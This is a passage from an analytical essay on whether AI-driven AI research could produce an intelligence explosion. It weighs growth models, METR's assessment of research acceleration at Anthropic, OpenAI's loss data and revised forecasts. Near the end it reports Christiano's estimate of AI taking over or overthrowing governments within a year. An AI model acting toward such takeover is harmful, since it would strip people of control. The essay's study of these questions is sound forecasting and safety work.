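The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because there is no public list of the AI research tasks that AI can already do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of this growth to software rather than extra training compute. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work lies in tasks of each length. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon brings within AI's reach about 60% of the working hours that were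 previously beyond it. Together, these figures imply that the share of work only people can do shrinks about 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges.

| Return | With baseline inputs | Median of draws | Middle 95% of draws | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
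| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the baseline because the ranges for *σ* and for the lengths of tasks extend further below their baseline values than above them. An explosion occurs in the 49% of draws where both returns are above 1. In another 37%, only capability improves fast enough, and in 7%, only efficiency does. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

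The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. No explosions occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produce one.

Sources disagree more about that rate than about any other input. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The most relevant estimate, 1.17 a year, tracks how quickly the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen. Used alone, it would give an efficiency return of 1.36. The lowest estimate is 0.09 because it counts only improvements that help small and large models equally. It would give a return of about 0.1.

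The capability estimate depends on how work is spread across long tasks, but only 15 of the tasks that Tadepalli used took people more than four hours. The model also treats any improvement on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker, so the model leaves out what the AI Futures Project considers the main driver of an explosion.

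### Would experiments run out of computing power?

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips on which those researchers test their ideas. Erdil and other sceptics think the need for experiments would stop an explosion, because a hundred million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. The severity of this problem depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much labour is added.

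In this made-up example, labour and compute matter equally at the start, and a company then adds labour but no compute.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.67 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | no gain | 2.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 100-fold | no gain | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 35-fold |
| 1,000-fold | no gain | 3.8-fold | 32-fold | 330-fold |

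At 0.67, which is the value Davidson used in 2023 for a broader set of bottlenecks, even unlimited labour gives only a fourfold gain.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have used much more compute per researcher. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, high enough to make an explosion plausible.

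But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can afford. The cost of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, and they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as knowledge accumulates. If they did, even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

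These estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations of companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the estimate of −0.10 especially unreliable. That estimate describes how companies responded to changes in the number of near-frontier experiments, but a constant ratio means that this number never changed.

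The main reply to the compute objection is that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Human researchers already do this, so a fixed advantage wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. An explosion would be more likely if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests, which is much of what the AI Futures Project means by "research taste". Companies with abundant AI labour could also turn to research that needs fewer chips.

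More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let the company train a stronger leading model with the same chips, so experiments near the frontier remain just as scarce. The objection also affects estimates of *r*. Experiment compute has grown faster than research staff, so counting it as part of research effort would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80.

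Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for running AI researchers and for training new models as further possible bottlenecks. A company that devoted more chips to experiments might therefore run short of chips for those uses instead.

Historical data probably can't settle the matter, because staff, chips and model sizes have all grown together. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments instead. A company could randomly assign different amounts of compute to comparable research teams and compare their progress. It could also record how often an improvement found in a small test survives at full scale, and whether AI predicts this better than people. Even without an experiment, a yearly breakdown of how companies divide their chips between research and training would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's work.

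### Tasks that resist automation

Progress could also stall because a few essential tasks are hard to automate. Economists call a version of this the Baumol effect. As some kinds of work become very productive, the kinds that don't improve make up more of the total cost and eventually limit overall growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019 and stressed that explosive economic growth depends on full automation. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti returned to it in 2026 under the name "weak links".

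Suppose research requires all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 90% of them instantly at no cost. If people move all their time to the remaining 10%, research goes only ten times as fast. For research to go 100 times as fast, AI would also have to do nine-tenths of that remaining 10%, which may well be the hardest part.

Tadepalli's model offers a reply, since it can explode even though it never reaches full automation. The share of tasks left to people only has to shrink quickly enough. At the baseline estimates, each doubling of research effort cuts that share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold. But the calculation assumes that the tasks AI can't do yet are simply longer versions of the ones it can. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike a researcher's decision about whether an odd result is worth pursuing, which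 may take only a few minutes. If AI remained bad at such decisions, longer time horizons wouldn't remove the bottleneck.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because so many of its results can be scored. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, replies that turning vague goals into scores that an AI can't cheat is most of the work. Patel answers that real advances tend to improve many scores at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but also turned out to be good at generating images.

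Wu also thought Patel had underestimated how much work goes into data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared the training data and model designs available from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate more of it artificially. Machine learning researchers do this without being experts in the subject matter, so an AI that can do their other work could plausibly do it too. Choosing what to measure is harder to score, so Wu's objection is still persuasive there.

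Better records would show which side is right. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. If it released the individual ratings every year, outsiders could see whether human work was shrinking in all kinds of task or becoming concentrated in a few where automation never advances.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

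The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't provided it.

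Part of his argument is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is the computer chip. By the 2010s, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the returns to research can still be high enough for an explosion, if each new idea adds enough to the research workforce. Over some forty years, transistor density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so the returns, *r*, were close to 5.

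That condition leads to Thorstad's more distinctive objection, which is that more transistors aren't the same as more intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear improvement in performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. If AI's intelligence follows the same pattern, it might not explode even if efficiency did. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and the relevant measure for takeoff is how much research an AI can do. Developers could measure this by giving successive models the same open research problems and the same chips, then comparing their progress with that of human teams.

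Thorstad also points out that physical limits must eventually stop any growth. But even if software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching its limits, it could still double ten times. At Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, those ten doublings would take about six months if the first took one month.

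## What measurements inside AI companies show

The simulations depend on figures that only the leading companies have, about staff, computing power and AI's help with research. Some of these figures became public in autumn 2026. METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon measurements, studied Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released data on their own progress.

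### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on what METR calls unprecedented access to the company's research data. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and saw figures on training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give it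 free use of their models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified, gradable tasks.

Part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress at a constant rate appears as a straight line. Anthropic's line became steeper after October 2025, but how much steeper depends on the analysis.

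| Models and method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including Anthropic's internal models | 1.9 times |
| An earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR's main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well, so 1.1 to 2.9 is a fairer range for the index. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

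Unreleased models are important to METR's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at the model called Mythos and no other change of pace. The newer internal models make that hard to believe, but progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. If so, the lasting change in Anthropic's pace is smaller than METR's headline figure.

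Readers can't check the strongest part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for takeoff, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

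Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

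### Is AI the cause?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR describes the 80% figure as a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty. If it refers to the extra progress, AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8. That factor would be 2.6 if the total speed-up were threefold, and 1.24 if it were 1.3-fold.

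The people interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI's help people now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

Company figures on AI-assisted work are much higher than METR's estimate, but they measure something else. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It identifies two "inflection points", one in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and one in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

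In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result, which came from emoji votes, as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Even accurate answers could be misleading, because AI also leads people to take on jobs that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who builds an elaborate data dashboard in an hour instead of two days has not gained two days of useful research. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may also still have to wait for a training run.

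The bend in Anthropic's scores may instead come from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models, by trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was really a doubling of OpenAI's pace, and that Anthropic's pace didn't double until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning training a year later.

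Epoch AI's public scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best released models gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year both before and after December 2025. These rates are rough calculations from the first and last model in each period. So in the first half of 2026 Anthropic caught up with and passed the best models from other companies, but the overall pace of improvement stayed about the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and it also attributed this to reasoning models.

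METR accepts part of this, since it thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains the faster pace. A year at that pace is weak evidence that AI sustains it, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted more than a year, with much weaker coding agents. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as good as METR's. METR's judgement still deserves extra weight, because its staff saw the rest of the evidence and, as Mowshowitz notes, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

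### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) tries to estimate by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute, whose growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Let *c* be the old growth rate of training compute and *s* that of software. If compute keeps growing at *c* while total progress doubles, software must grow *m* times as fast as before, where

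*c* + *ms* = 2(*c* + *s*), so *m* = 2 + *c*/*s*

If software used to supply half of all progress, *m* is 3, and if it supplied two-thirds, *m* is 2.5. Cotra also arrives at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that growth in compute did not speed up. METR's findings support the second assumption.

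Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If the supply of experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling output takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

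A Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between the two very different estimates that Whitfill and Wu made from company data. The table shows how much labour the same speed-ups would need at other elasticities, if labour and compute still matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
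|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.67 | 5.8 times | 39 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |

METR's finding, in the top row, bears on the older dispute about compute bottlenecks. If extra labour were useless without more experiments, AI could not have sped up software progress just by doing researchers' work for them. So if METR is right about the cause of the speed-up, either compute limits progress less than sceptics thought or AI has helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

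Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when discoveries come faster. The human staff grows at about the same rate as before, so AI's uplift must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. If the problems are now 30% harder than they would have been at the old pace, research input must be 30% larger. Research input scales with the square root of labour, so labour must be about 1.7 times as large, and an uplift of 6 at the start has to become 10. Cotra's own guess for today is about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

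Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. Giving each researcher a team of ten to direct would achieve far less. Cotra is struck by how well the estimate of 10 agrees with the Slack polls, but emoji votes are weak support for an estimate that could easily have come out at 5 or 40.

Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing as models improve, and notes that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But her third assumption, that ideas get harder to find, is a reason to doubt that extrapolation. If the uplift stayed at 10, progress would gradually fall back from twice its old pace. For progress to speed up again, the uplift would have to grow faster than the problems get harder. One year of doubled progress doesn't show whether it will, which is what *r* was meant to measure.

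### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is lower when a model predicts text better. To calculate it, one gives the model some text, looks up the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

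The table gives values that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) took from Pachocki's article. It also gives the typical probability that each value implies for the correct next piece of text.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
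| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes just under one at the new rate.

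This bend is much sharper than Anthropic's, but it may have a fairly ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power it had already accumulated. The long flat stretch before the drop supports this, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

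Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small. It also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, and a model's loss depends on how long the pieces are. But that change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a bend in 2026.

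Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures this effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. At a constant loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

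So loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean capability is rising seven times as fast. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

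Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. With two companies' curves, outsiders can start to check whether a steep fall in loss follows the adoption of AI assistance or just one company's difficulties with pretraining.

### Google's steady trend and Epoch AI's own work

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

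Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was more enthusiastic in an interview published at the end of November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim may be consistent with the October report, since AI could do a large part of the work behind each model while overall progress stays on its old trend because good ideas are getting harder to find. The pace may also have changed after October. For now, the report is better evidence because it included a measured trend, which the interview lacked.

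Google's steady index would be surprising if AI assistance alone could double the pace of progress. Google's staff may use AI less well than Anthropic's or have weaker models, or Anthropic's speed-up may come more from changes in training than METR thinks.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

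In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The AI Futures Project calls the skill they lacked research taste, and it drives the feedback loop in the project's takeoff model. A company can work around these weaknesses while its researchers choose among the results. If AI chose instead, its preference for its own work could send research in the wrong direction, and faster coding would not help.

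Epoch AI's test is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up research enormously without completing whole tasks to a professional standard. But the 17-point gap between two models with similar index scores shows how much a benchmark index can miss. AECI could rise twice as fast while the skills that matter most for automating research improve more slowly.

### Telling a faster trend from a compounding one

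Progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1, and OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February, whatever the reason. The data can't yet show whether the speed-up will compound. METR's main comparison is between the average slopes before and after a date, so it can show that the slope changed but not whether the new slope is itself rising.

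It is too early to tell a steady pace from an accelerating one. In METR's data, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year. At that pace, it will gain 14.5 points in six months. If the pace instead doubles over the course of each year, it will gain 17.3 points in the same six months. The difference of about 3 points is no more than the margin of error that Epoch AI attaches to a single leading model's ECI score. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a difference that would be easy to detect.

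Other measurements could give an answer sooner, most directly a repeated experiment on labour uplift. Anthropic could randomly assign research tasks to staff using either its newest model or one from a year earlier, and compare how much useful work they complete. Cotra's reasoning implies that uplift must keep rising even to sustain the present pace, so flat uplift over several quarters would count strongly against compounding. Rising uplift would count in favour of compounding only if overall progress also sped up.

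Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. This would show how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If AI were speeding up research on methods, the compute needed to reach a given loss should fall faster and faster, even after allowing for growth in staff and experiments. Working through a backlog of old ideas would instead produce one large improvement, followed by a return to roughly the earlier rate.

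METR also recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. The intervals between these dates roughly indicate generation time, which Ord's work shows matters as much as the gain from each round. If the intervals shrink while the gains stay as large, the loop is getting faster. Anthropic could probably publish the dates after a delay without revealing its methods.

Comparing companies would help identify the cause, and Google DeepMind's index is especially worth watching for this. If reasoning training explains the doubling, each company should speed up once and then continue at a steady rate, as OpenAI did after 2024. If AI assistance explains it, companies should speed up soon after adopting equally good tools, and again as the tools improve.

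All of these comparisons need tests that the next models won't max out. Such tests are becoming difficult to create, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) acknowledges. Epoch AI's method of grading real work by hand is slow, but it can still register improvement, and it covers the open-ended judgement that AECI largely leaves out. If scores on such work began to rise as fast as scores on well-specified tasks, the case for compounding would be much stronger.

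## What forecasters expect and how their forecasts have moved

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within three weeks, several prominent forecasters had brought forward their dates for superintelligence, and others had explained why they hadn't. Such forecasts combine growth models and company data with the forecaster's own judgement. The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full public record of its forecasts and mistakes, which gives some idea of how far to trust that judgement.

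### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later because they thought the process might well take much longer but could hardly go much faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

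The scenario contains enough dates and numbers for anyone to check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how far each quantity had moved with the predicted change. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Overall, progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if every prediction is counted equally instead of being averaged within categories first.

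At 65% of the pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. With more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026, and in August they put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures used.

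These grades are weak evidence about takeoff, because they cover only the years before it. Someone who expected AI to keep improving at its recent rate, with no explosion at the end, could have earned similar marks for 2025. The measure closest to takeoff, how much AI speeds up software research, was behind schedule, mainly because the authors later lowered their estimate of how large the speedup was when they wrote the scenario.

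### Later, then sooner

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. Newspapers reported the change, The Guardian under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". The group said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

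The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The Automated Coder is the milestone at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's expected wait had shrunk from almost four years to a little over two. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

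One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. Another was that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Outsiders can check the doubling rate against data, but Kokotajlo's new estimate is a judgement about a threshold that nobody knows how to measure.

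By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. He was slightly more confident than his model's results implied, because three methods of predicting the Automated Coder agreed. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

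Three months later the whole group expected the SAR in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is AI that can outperform top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

### An outcome with odds below 4%

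METR attributed about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Lifland and colleagues therefore put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

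Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so a single miss proves little. But this miss concerned the acceleration that drives takeoff in the model, and the outcome was even less likely in the other forecasters' versions. The miss was also in the part of the model that the group changed in December. The group had lowered the speed-up it expected from partly automated research, and that change now looks like a mistake.

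Alternatively, METR's estimates, which it called uncertain, may be too high. Someone who fully trusted the August model should have doubted the new figure. If the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 was 4% beforehand, and METR's findings were five times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, the chance rises only to 17%. Even if the findings were 20 times as likely, it rises only to 45%.

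Many of the model's inputs were guesses, so nobody should have trusted it that much, and the group sensibly gave METR's evidence more weight. But the group then used the same model to predict what comes next, keeping only the simulations in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November. The table compares the result with those from the group's simpler methods.

| Method | Expected arrival of the SAR |
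|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
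| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The first row is the least convincing. In the typical surviving simulation, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest otherwise. However, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, the model Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If AI is speeding up research mainly through fast coding, these simulations produce the right speed-up from the wrong cause and probably predict too much further acceleration.

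The date also moves later if the simulations must match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May as well. Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation for the model's failure. Until they do, the simpler extrapolations are a better basis for a date, though most of them leave out further acceleration and so are little help in predicting the shape of takeoff.

### Christiano's two one-in-three estimates

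In the 2021 debate, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff, by his own test of how quickly world output doubles, and 10–20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined. Both estimates were about how sudden a takeoff would be, whenever it came.

In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go ahead at full speed.

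Christiano's view of how takeoff works seems to have changed much less than his dates. His main short-term worry is that AI is automating more and more of AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. He described much the same feedback in 2021, and it requires no jump in capability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano does say there is very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth", but in context he is talking about how well people would handle superintelligence arriving so soon, with poor security and pressure not to slow down. He is not predicting a break in the capability curve.

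The new dates make the economic part of Christiano's old argument harder to defend. World output has been growing far too slowly to complete a four-year doubling by November 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his own test. As Yudkowsky expected, weaker AI would not have transformed the economy first. Christiano could still be right that capability rose continuously. The takeoff could also still count as slow by his test if factories and regulation held the economy back for several years after superintelligence arrived.

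### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the other sceptics

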